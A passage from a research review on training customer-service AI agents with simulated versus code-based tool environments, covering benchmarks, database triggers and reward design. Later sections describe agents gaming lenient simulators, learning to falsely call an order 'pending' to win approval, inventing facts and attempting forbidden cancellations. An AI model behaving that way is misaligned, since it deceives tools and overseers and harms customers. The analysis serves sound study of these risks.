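| Qwen3-8B | 26.44 | 31.30 | 26.44 | 33.45 |
| Qwen3-14B | 36.69 | 31.39 | 31.03 | 39.03 |

Models trained with the full version of Agent World Model scored between 2 and 9 points higher than those trained with the simulator, at every model size. Two of the three models did worse after training with the simulator than before. On the shop tasks, the largest model's score fell from 65% to 49% after training with the simulator, but was 64% after training with code.

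Much of code's advantage may come from a more accurate reward rather than from more consistent tool responses. When the judge saw only the transcript, without the database report, agents trained on real code averaged 24.4%, slightly below the 25.5% of those trained with the simulator. On BFCL, a function-calling benchmark, they averaged 57.6, compared with 58.6 for the simulator and 66.9 for real code with the database report. A simulated shop has no database, so its judge presumably relied on the transcript too.

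A stored state makes that better reward possible, so this is still an argument for code. But a developer who generates a backend and then judges only the transcript may gain little from it. In one of the paper's examples, a failed tool call misled the agent into creating a duplicate event and adding a session to it. The later calls succeeded and the transcript looked convincing, but the database report showed that the original event hadn't changed.

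The report alone was no better than the transcript alone. When a program set the reward from the database changes and the agent's answer, the average on τ²-Bench was 24.7%. According to the paper, this was because faults in the generated environments led the program to fail agents that had acted correctly. A judge could recognise these cases from the transcript.

Wang and colleagues argue that code is also faster, because a simulator needs a language-model call at every step. If each rollout took 8.5 steps, the average for a strong agent on these tasks, 96 training steps of 1,024 rollouts each would require more than 800,000 simulated responses.

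GPT-5's judgements cost about $1.80 per training step. If a simulated response cost as much as a judgement, simulation would add about $15 per training step, or nearly $1,500 for one training run. Generating all 1,000 environments costs about $570 at the reported rate, and developers can reuse them for every later model.

Agent World Model omits much of what makes customer service difficult. It has no simulated customer, its tasks assume the user has already logged in, and none of them requires a refusal. These omissions may be why models trained with EnvScaler, whose training data includes conversations with a simulated user, did better on τ²-Bench despite the blocked tasks. The 4B model scored 29.0% and the 8B model scored 39.4%. Wang and colleagues suggest another reason, that the tasks from which EnvScaler derives its environments may overlap with the benchmark.

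### LOGIGEN: policy rules as database triggers

In Ana's shop, the rule about pending orders is in the code, but the rule about refunds is only in the written policy. In *LOGIGEN*, a project led by Baidu, Zeng, Lu and colleagues (2026) have a language model translate such written rules into triggers. A trigger is a short piece of database code that runs automatically whenever a program adds or changes a record. The status test in cancel_order constrains only that function, but a trigger applies to every write, including those by a tool whose code omits the rule.

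Three language-model agents build each environment. The Architect expands a few business rules into a full policy, then writes the database tables and triggers. The Set Designer fills the database with records close to the policy's limits, such as a trip with two flight bookings when the maximum is three. The Explorer tries actions until it reaches a customer's goal without violating a trigger, and the resulting database becomes the expected final state. The pipeline produced more than 2,000 environments and 20,000 tasks.

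For Ana's refund, suppose that each order record has a field paid_with, which contains the original payment method, and a field refund_to, which the agent fills in when it cancels the order. The trigger could look like this:

```sql
CREATE TRIGGER refund_to_original_method
BEFORE UPDATE ON orders
WHEN NEW.status = 'cancelled' AND NEW.refund_to IS NOT OLD.paid_with
BEGIN
  SELECT RAISE(ABORT, 'Refund must go to the original payment method');
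END;
```

OLD is the record before the write, and NEW is the record as the write would leave it. If the agent tries to cancel the lamp and enters Ana's credit card, refund_to differs from paid_with, so the database rejects the write. The lamp stays pending, and the agent receives the message. A second trigger, which runs after a successful cancellation, can add the $60 to the gift card so that the tools don't have to.

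Zeng and colleagues give a complete example about business travel, in which a trigger checks refund amounts. An employee who cancels a flight soon after booking gets the full price back, and one who cancels later gets half. The trigger rejects any incorrect amount and includes the correct one in the error message.

As with a simulator that enforces the policy, an agent could learn to rely on warnings that a company's real tools may not give. LOGIGEN's reward partly counters this. Let dₜ be the number of record differences between the database after turn t and the expected final state. Progress is approximately

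Pₜ = 1 − dₜ / d₀,

with a minimum of 0. An accepted call earns Pₜ − Pₜ₋₁, and a write that violates policy earns a fixed penalty instead. Suppose the agent first tries the credit card and then uses the gift card. The rollout ends in the correct state, but the first attempt still receives a lower advantage than the other steps.

Training on this data raised a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model's score on τ²-Bench from 40.7% to 79.5%. None of the experiments separates the effect of the triggers from that of the tasks or the training method. The reinforcement-learning stage added 20 points on the shop tasks but only 14 on the airline tasks, and an 8-billion-parameter model showed a similar gap. The gap may arise because the agent has come to depend on rejections and the airline's tools enforce few rules, but the faulty tasks that auditors found in the airline domain could also explain it.

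### Mistakes in generated rules

A small error in a trigger can have large effects. In the refund trigger, replacing IS NOT with the more common != would let the agent cancel Ana's order with an empty refund_to field, leaving her without the lamp or the money. This is because SQL treats a comparison with a missing value as neither true nor false.

LOGIGEN uses a language model to compare its triggers with the policy and a program to confirm that the SQL runs. Despite these checks, the travel example appears to contain an error. The policy allows at most three active flight bookings per trip, and a trigger rejects a new booking once the trip's stored count has reached three. But the printed triggers update that count only when an existing booking changes status, not when the agent adds a new one, so an agent could add a fourth pending flight.

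These checks also don't test the generated policy itself. The business rules supplied to the Architect require a manager's approval for flights over $1,000. The policy the Architect wrote exempts last-minute bookings, so an employee could avoid the approval by booking late. The database enforces this exemption as written, and an agent trained in this environment would learn it as a normal company rule.

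### What a database cannot check

A trigger can test only what the database and the attempted write contain, which is enough for rules about statuses, amounts, limits, dates and roles. It can't check whether Ana has agreed to the cancellation, because the conversation isn't in the shop's records. LOGIGEN's travel policy requires the agent to summarise every change and get an explicit yes, but none of the printed triggers enforces this.

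Adding a customer_agreed field would not help if the agent fills it in, because the trigger would test only the agent's claim. The customer could fill it in instead. Simulated customers in τ²-Bench have their own tools, so a developer could give Ana a confirm_cancellation tool and have the trigger require her confirmation. This is realistic if the real shop has a confirmation button. If customers consent in the chat, a person or a language model still has to read the conversation and check that Ana said yes before the write.

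Rules about verifying a customer's identity through questions, or about giving accurate information, have the same limitation. Other rules depend on facts that the shop can't observe. For example, if a shop refunds only damaged goods, a trigger can check that the agent entered "damaged" as the reason, but not that the item is actually damaged.

### Code based on real services

Developers can derive a service's rules from a real service instead of having a language model invent them. *MCP-Persona*, a benchmark for agents that use personal apps such as Slack and Instagram, derives them from recorded calls. Annotators wrote valid calls for each tool and ran them on live servers through test accounts. A language model altered these calls to produce the invalid ones mentioned earlier, and another model checked the error messages.

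A language model used these recordings to write a Python program for each tool. The program reads and changes a stored tree of records, such as a user's calendars and the events in each calendar. If the agent tries to add an event to a calendar that doesn't exist, the program returns an error. *MCP-Persona* describes these imitations as highly accurate for services that mainly perform operations.

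Code written this way can reproduce only the rules that appear in the recordings. If nobody tried to cancel a delivered order during the recording, the generated cancel_order would probably not check the order's status. A retailer could record such attempts on a test copy of its order system, but an outside developer usually has no access to one.

*Scaling Agentic Capabilities via Grounded Interaction Synthesis* also starts from real software, converting existing tool servers into tested functions. This should preserve more of a service's actual behaviour than an LLM simulation would, but it requires a suitable existing server.

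### Where simulators still help

Code works well for calls that return a stored record but poorly for open-ended outputs. If Ana asks whether a lamp is bright enough for reading, the agent might search the web for reviews, and no short program can produce realistic results for every possible query. Song and colleagues list web search among the areas that EnvScaler barely supports. Agent World Model deliberately leaves out news sites and other services that mainly provide information. A language model can generate plausible search results for any query, and small differences between two searches do little harm if no later database write depends on them.

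Simulation is also useful for services that don't exist yet, although this argument for it has weakened. A company can simulate a planned tool immediately from its description alone, but a language model can now turn the same description into code for about a dollar. Simulation mainly saves work while the design is still changing, because developers can edit the description without regenerating the code, database and tests each time.

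Simulators also have broader coverage, because they can respond to any valid call, while a bug in generated code can make a task impossible. In the comparison by Wang and colleagues, the 8B model trained with the simulator scored 29.2% on telecom tasks, against 23.5% for the one trained with code. This result was an exception, but it shows that simulated training isn't always worse. For a shop's records, however, a simulator may keep the conversation going by inventing data, which is harder to repair than a visible error.

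Developers can combine the two methods by using code and a database to handle orders, balances and refunds, and a language model to write text such as reviews and search results. The model could not then change a record, and a program could check every order number in the model's text against the database before the agent receives the text.

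## What inconsistent responses do to the trained agent

Simulated tools make many mistakes, yet training with them often improves agents on benchmarks that have real databases. Li and colleagues tested their agents on the airline and shop tasks of τ²-Bench, where code runs every tool call. The table shows the percentage of tasks that Qwen3-8B, a small open model, completed after each kind of training.

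| Training | Airline | Shop | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 16.0 | 31.6 | 23.8 |
| 5,000 seed conversations from APIGen-MT | 22.7 | 48.7 | 35.7 |
| 90,000 conversations simulated from those seeds | 46.7 | 51.9 | 49.3 |
| The same, then reinforcement learning with a simulated environment | 49.0 | 52.9 | 51.0 |

A Qwen model with 32 billion parameters rose from 36.9 to 58.9 after training on the simulated conversations, passing GPT-4o's 54.2. The simulator did not control the tools in this test, so any account of the harm from inconsistent responses has to be compatible with this large gain.

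### What the simulated conversations added

Training on the simulated data beats training on the seeds mainly on the airline tasks, where it puts Qwen3-8B 24 points ahead, compared with about 3 points on the retail tasks. For Qwen2.5-7B, the leads are 17 and 2 points. The airline result is hard to interpret because an agent that did nothing passed 38% of the airline tasks in the original τ-bench. τ²-Bench corrects some faulty tasks, but an agent can probably still gain points there by making fewer changes, whether or not it understands why a change would be wrong.

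The simulated set was also 18 times as large as the seed set. To separate size from quality, Li and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on equal numbers of seed and simulated conversations for each benchmark (5,000 of each for τ²-Bench). The simulated conversations gave better results on τ²-Bench and similar results on office, web and operating-system tasks, so size can't be the whole explanation.

The model that writes the conversations matters a great deal, however. In another experiment, Li and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 15,000 conversations from either GPT-5 or o4-mini. These are its scores next to those of the version trained on the seeds:

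| Training data for Qwen2.5-7B | Airline | Shop |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 seed conversations | 22.0 | 38.7 |
| 15,000 conversations by o4-mini | 20.0 | 28.7 |
| 15,000 conversations by GPT-5 | 30.0 | 40.2 |

Training on o4-mini's conversations produced a worse agent than training on the seeds, even with three times as much data. o4-mini is a capable agent, averaging 63.2 on this benchmark, and its conversations were as useful as GPT-5's for the office tasks. One possible explanation is that its customer records are less consistent than GPT-5's, which would matter more in a shop than in an office. But GPT-5 also wrote the customer's and the agent's parts, and those may have been better than o4-mini's.

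The way fine-tuning works helps explain why false tool outputs do limited damage. Li and colleagues compute the training loss only on the agent's own text:

L = − Σ log π(yₜ | y₁, …, yₜ₋₁), summed over positions t in the agent's text,

where yₜ is a token, a word or piece of a word, and π is the probability that the model assigns to it. A false order status enters only as context. If the agent looks up an order, finds it pending, asks Ana for confirmation and then cancels it, the sequence is a good lesson even if the simulator invented the order.

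The conversations also depended partly on a real environment, because τ-bench's code had computed the tool outputs in the seed examples. A developer without such examples shouldn't expect the same result.

Reinforcement learning in the simulated environment added only 2.3 points on the 50 airline tasks and 1.0 on the 114 shop tasks, or roughly one more task in each domain. Li and colleagues did not compare this with reinforcement learning on τ²-Bench's real tools, because training with them would still need a simulated customer. Wang and colleagues compared code and simulation directly for Agent World Model, and code did better at every model size, although their training tasks did not include customers.

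*CM2* overstates Li and colleagues' result when it cites their work as showing that language models can "faithfully simulate environment feedback". As Liu and colleagues point out, the earlier work on simulators did not define fidelity as something to measure. The benchmark scores show that the conversations were useful for training, which is possible even if many of the tool outputs were wrong.

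### A simulated office that beat the real one

OfficeBench provides the most surprising evidence in favour of simulation. After supervised fine-tuning, Qwen2.5-7B completed 57.8% of two-application tasks and 27.3% of three-application tasks. Reinforcement learning in the real environment raised these scores to 60.8% and 28.6%, while training in the simulated environment raised them to 64.7% and 34.5%.

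Li and colleagues link the difference to more helpful error messages, such as the one explaining a conflict with a lunch break. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), a survey of language models as simulators, interprets the result as evidence that simulation gives more consistent training signals than noisy real environments. The lunch-break example supports the claim about helpfulness but not the one about consistency, since the real environment gave a fixed message.

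Other differences could have contributed. The simulator's prompt contained the task's test data, so it had less need to invent records, and o4-mini also decided the reward. The simulated environment's lead may also be small in absolute terms. Most of the reported scores fit a test of 51 two-application tasks and 55 three-application tasks. If that was the test, the lead was about two tasks in one group and three in the other.

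Even if better error messages caused the whole gain, the gain might not extend to following company policy, because real tools often give no warning when an agent breaks a rule.

### Learning to ask the customer

*Mock Worlds, Real Skills* gives cleaner evidence that simulated tools can train useful agents, because its 15,096 training tasks did not start from airline or shop conversations. Its SynthAgent system used an open model with 30 billion parameters to simulate both the tools and the customer. The table shows the trained agents' scores on τ²-Bench.

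| Training for Qwen3-8B | Airline | Telecom | Shop |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 15.0 | 8.8 | 32.5 |
| Mathematics and search tasks only | 22.0 | 26.1 | 38.2 |
| Simulated tool tasks added, with full instructions | 22.0 | 28.9 | 35.3 |
| Simulated tool tasks added, with details hidden | 34.5 | 38.2 | 57.2 |

A model with 14 billion parameters also improved, from 22.0 to 40.0 on the airline tasks and from 39.5 to 58.6 on the shop tasks. Agents can learn something from simulated tools that carries over to real ones.

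The third row suggests that the agents learn to ask for missing information. When the agent received full instructions, adding simulated tools barely helped. The large gain came only when the task hid important details that the agent had to get from the customer before acting. Asking for a missing order number is a useful habit whether or not later tool outputs are consistent. This may also be why a larger tool simulator did not produce better agents in the same paper.

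In these experiments, reinforcement learning produced much larger gains than supervised fine-tuning on the same amount of data, using conversations by Qwen3-235B. The paper attributes the difference to the variety of situations that an agent meets when it explores. That variety is an advantage of simulation, but exploring also leads the agent into situations for which the simulator has no records.

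### PayPal's gains inside the simulator

Chuang and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-30B on GPT-5's successful conversations, which raised its completion rate from 65.64% to 77.34%. The improvement was greatest in conversations of five or more turns, where the rate rose from 42.75% to 69.44%. With the weaker Qwen3-235B as the teacher instead of GPT-5, the overall rate still rose to 70.87%.

Training the model on its own successful attempts helped much less, raising the rate only to 67.11%, a gain of 1.5 points that chance could explain. Most of the improvement therefore came from learning from a stronger agent, and relatively little came from using the environment to select good attempts.

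The 51 test scenarios were new to the trained agent, but language models still simulated the tools and judged the results. If the simulator approves refunds that PayPal's real systems would reject, an agent can improve its score by requesting them without becoming more useful. Chuang and colleagues did not test the trained agent on a real backend.

The researchers repeated the test with other models as simulator and judge. With Gemini 2.5 Pro in all roles, the fine-tuned agent led the original by 15 points, a larger lead than in the default setup. This makes it unlikely that the agent had merely learned the quirks of one simulator. But it may still have learned to exploit a weakness that both simulators share, such as accepting an agent's claim about an order.

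*PhGPO* (2026), a method for training agents to plan long sequences of tool calls, likewise uses simulated tools for both training and evaluation. Its simulator receives a shortened history of recent calls, so the prompt may omit an early write. Testing an agent with the same simulator can't show whether the agent has adapted to such omissions.

### Experiments that make the simulator worse

The best way to measure the harm would be to vary only the accuracy of the tool responses, train an agent on each version, and test all the agents with tools that run on real code. No study covered here does quite this for customer service. *Scaling Agent Learning via Experience Synthesis* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) comes closest with DreamGym, which trains agents on simulated web and household tasks.

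DreamGym's simulator is an 8-billion-parameter language model trained on recordings from the real environments. For each action, it receives the history, the task and some similar past experiences, then generates reasoning about the consequences, followed by the next state and the reward. Chen and colleagues trained some agents with this simulator and others in the real environments, then tested all of them in the real environments. The table shows success rates averaged over three agent models trained with GRPO.

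| Test environment | Trained in the real environment | Trained in the simulator | Simulator first, then real |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop (online shopping) | 64.4 | 63.8 | 72.5 |
| ALFWorld (household tasks) | 72.0 | 66.5 | 74.4 |
| WebArena-Lite (websites) | 6.5 | 11.7 | 11.6 |

The household tasks resemble a shop's records in that the agent changes the state and later actions depend on those changes. If it puts a cup in a cabinet, the cup must still be there later. Training in the real environment gave better results on these tasks for all three models, with both GRPO and PPO, another common algorithm. The simulator's errors are a plausible cause, although the experiment doesn't isolate their effect.

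The WebArena-Lite results are weaker evidence for simulation than they appear. Chen and colleagues could run only four servers for training in the real environment, some attempts failed to execute, and the environment scored some tasks incorrectly. The paper's text also reports success rates above 30% for the simulator-trained agents, but the highest rate for these agents in the results table is 14.5%.

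A short period of real training seems to make up for much of what simulation misses. The agents in the last column trained on 5,000 real steps after the simulated training, while those in the first column trained on 80,000. A company might finish an agent's training on a small test copy of its order system, though nobody has shown that this corrects what the agent has wrongly learned about company policy.

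Chen and colleagues also removed the simulator's reasoning. In GPT-4o's evaluation of 100 sampled trajectories, the simulator hallucinated more and produced less informative states without it. In the real environments, agents trained with this weaker simulator scored 55.8% instead of 63.9% on WebShop and 7.3% instead of 13.3% on WebArena-Lite. This is the most direct evidence that a less accurate simulator can produce a worse agent. However, the simulator also predicts the rewards, so wrong rewards could account for part of the drop.

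Removing the history instead made the simulated responses much less consistent, but Chen and colleagues report no agent scores for that version.

### A guarantee that needs very accurate tools

The same paper offers a mathematical argument that agents can improve despite an imperfect simulator. Let J(π) be the total reward that an agent π can expect in the real environment. If training in the simulator changes π to π′, then

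J(π′) − J(π) ≥ G − K − 2[ε_R / (1 − γ) + 2γR_max ε_P / (1 − γ)²].

G is the estimated gain inside the simulator, and K is a penalty that grows with the size of the update. R_max is the largest possible reward for one step, and γ, which is below 1, reduces the weight of later rewards. ε_R is the largest error in any reward, and ε_P is the largest difference between the real and simulated probabilities of what happens next. For a tool with only one correct result in each situation, ε_P is the chance of a wrong result in the situation the simulator handles worst.

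The formula shows that both wrong rewards and wrong state changes can cancel a gain, but its guarantee is of little practical use. Suppose the rewards are perfect, γ is 0.9, R_max is 1 and the simulator is wrong at most 2% of the time in any situation. The last term is then 7.2. An agent that earns a single reward of 1 for finishing a task can improve by at most 1, so the formula can't guarantee a gain unless ε_P is below about 0.3%.

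Training can still succeed when the guarantee fails. Chen and colleagues argue that agents need varied and informative experience with plausible consequences, not a perfect copy of the environment, and their results partly support this. Their claim that both errors can be "very small" in practice is less well supported, because they measure neither. Using the worst case is also realistic for policy, since a simulator that handles every lookup correctly but always approves the cancellation of a delivered order would have excellent average accuracy but an ε_P of 1.

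### How an agent could learn the wrong habits

*The Sim-to-Real Gap of Foundation Model Agents* (2026) divides the differences between simulated and real environments into observations, actions, state changes and rewards. A single bad simulation of Ana's kettle order could involve three of them. The agent observes a false "pending" status, its cancellation changes the order's state when the real shop would have refused it, and the judge rewards the cancellation.

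The agent might also learn to invent facts if it trains on conversations in which the agent states something that nobody has told it. Suppose a generated agent tells Ana that her gift card number ends in 4821, although no earlier message or tool output contains those digits. The training loss covers the agent's words, so the model learns to produce an unsupported number. Repeating an invented tool output is not a problem in itself, since an agent should normally report what a tool returns. The risk is especially high with whole-conversation simulators because the same model writes both the agent and the shop. None of the training studies compares how often agents invent facts before and after simulated training, so this harm has not been measured.

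Khedar and colleagues argue that conflicting tool outputs teach an agent to tolerate contradictions. In their example, two specialised agents, one for finance and one for disputes, return incompatible facts because they don't share state. If the main agent carries on as though nothing were wrong and the conversation passes the filter, training reinforces that behaviour. Khedar and colleagues did not train an agent to test this argument.

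The habit could cause trouble even though a real database rarely contradicts itself, because customers often contradict the database. If Ana says that her kettle never arrived but the order is marked "delivered", the agent should investigate the conflict, not choose whichever version lets it finish. Some exposure to conflicting information could even be useful, provided that the training examples show the agent noticing the conflict and checking it.

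An agent can also learn that forbidden actions succeed. If the simulator cancels the order for the delivered kettle and the judge accepts the result, reinforcement learning makes the agent more likely to attempt that cancellation again. In supervised fine-tuning, the same conversation becomes an example to imitate. This follows from how both methods work, but no one has measured how often it happens with simulated customer-service tools.

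*Gecko* measures one part of the problem, the effect of simulated tool responses on a language-model judge. It reports that the judge correctly recognised 96.7% of successes when the tools were real and 91.3% when they were simulated. The judge recognised 87.5% of failures in both cases, so in that test simulation made it reject more good work but not accept more failures. Even with real tools, the judge accepted one failure in eight, and a training algorithm can reinforce whatever those failures have in common.

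### Exploiting a lenient simulator

Reinforcement learning favours behaviour that earns reward, even if it works only because of a weakness in the simulator. Zeng and colleagues observed this with simulated customers. When the customer model ran at a temperature of 0.1, which made its phrasing predictable, the agent's training reward kept rising while its performance with other customer models got worse. A customer at temperature 1.0, with more varied wording, did not cause the same decline. The tools in these experiments used a real database, so the result shows that agents can exploit simulated customers but doesn't show whether they exploit simulated tools.

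The same process could easily occur with tools that take requests in plain language, as PayPal's do. Suppose the shop has already delivered the kettle in order W200, but the simulator approves 10% of requests that say "Cancel W200" and 60% of those that say "Cancel Ana's pending order W200". If the judge accepts every approved cancellation and the two wordings are equally common, the average reward is 0.35, with a standard deviation of about 0.48. The average advantage is −0.52 for the neutral wording and +0.52 for the wording that falsely calls the order pending. Training then favours the false claim, even if the agent never forms anything like an intention to deceive.

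More varied responses helped with simulated customers but would be risky for tools. A customer may phrase a request in many ways without changing what the agent should do, whereas random variation in an order's status changes the correct action. Developers can safely vary the wording of tool messages if the records behind them stay fixed.

*Bridging the Agent-World Gap* describes a related failure called hallucination drift, in which an agent explores situations absent from the simulator's training and receives increasingly unrealistic responses. An accuracy test run before the agent's training may miss this, because the mix of calls to the simulator changes as the agent learns.

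### Why company policy is especially vulnerable

Whether a policy allows an action depends on the facts. In Ana's shop, the agent may cancel order W100 if it is pending and must refuse if it is not. Suppose the simulator returns "pending" at one lookup and "delivered" at the next, with no shipment or other event in between. The policy would allow the agent to cancel based on the first output but not the second. The agent can look up the order again or pass the case to a person, but if it has to choose between cancelling and refusing, it can't use the policy to determine which is correct.

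The judge still has to assign a reward. If it reads only the conversation, it may treat a successful cancellation as evidence that the order was pending. Suppose it treats the order as pending in half of the conversations where the agent refuses, but in 70% of those where the agent cancels. If the reward is 1 for an action judged correct and 0 otherwise, refusing earns 0.5 on average and cancelling earns 0.7. The reward then favours cancellation even if the scenario's author meant the order to have already been delivered.

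An expected final state can prevent this mistake, but an agent that follows the rule after seeing a false status then earns no reward, so training discourages it from checking.

A simple calculation shows when this becomes serious. Let q be the share of scenarios in which the order is truly pending, and let c be the chance that the simulator shows the true status. The reward is 1 if the agent's action fits the true status and 0 otherwise. An agent that checks the status and follows the rule earns c on average. An agent that always cancels earns q. Training favours the rule only if

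c > q.

If half of the orders are pending, even a fairly unreliable simulator gives the agent a reason to check the status. If 95% are pending and the simulator shows the right status 94% of the time, the agent does slightly better by ignoring the rule. Rules that rarely forbid anything therefore need the most accurate simulation. Customer-service datasets often contain few cases in which the agent should refuse, because the pipelines that generate them build tasks around successful writes.

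SynthAgent avoids part of the problem in the way it defines its rules. Its reward is

R = v × (g + u) / 2,

where g is the share of subgoals that the agent completed and u is the share of required questions that it asked. The value of v is 1 normally and 0 if the agent did anything that the task forbids, so a violation cancels the entire reward. In the newsletter task, the agent must not transcribe a recording longer than 90 seconds and has to confirm the length first. The simulated customer supplies it, and the task's hidden background states that her recordings can last up to 90 seconds. A shop's rules depend much more on statuses and payments that the tools return, and a strict penalty doesn't help if those facts are wrong.

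None of the training studies isolates the effect of inconsistent tool responses on policy adherence. An experiment could train agents with τ²-Bench-style tools that run as code, falsify a fixed share of the outputs for each agent (for example 0%, 2% or 10%), and then test every agent with the same unaltered tools. It would need to count forbidden writes and missing confirmations separately from the overall success rate, which also depends on skills such as finding the right order.

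The existing airline scores are only indirect evidence of how simulated training affects rule-following. GPT-4o's success on those tasks fell sharply when Yao, Shinn and colleagues removed the written policy from its prompt, and both Simia and SynthAgent raised Qwen3-8B's airline score substantially. Simulated training therefore doesn't seem to destroy an agent's ability to follow rules in general. It could still make the agent less likely to follow particular rules, especially those about consent, which the final-state check doesn't test. Neither the Simia paper nor the SynthAgent paper reports how often its agents made changes that the policy forbade.
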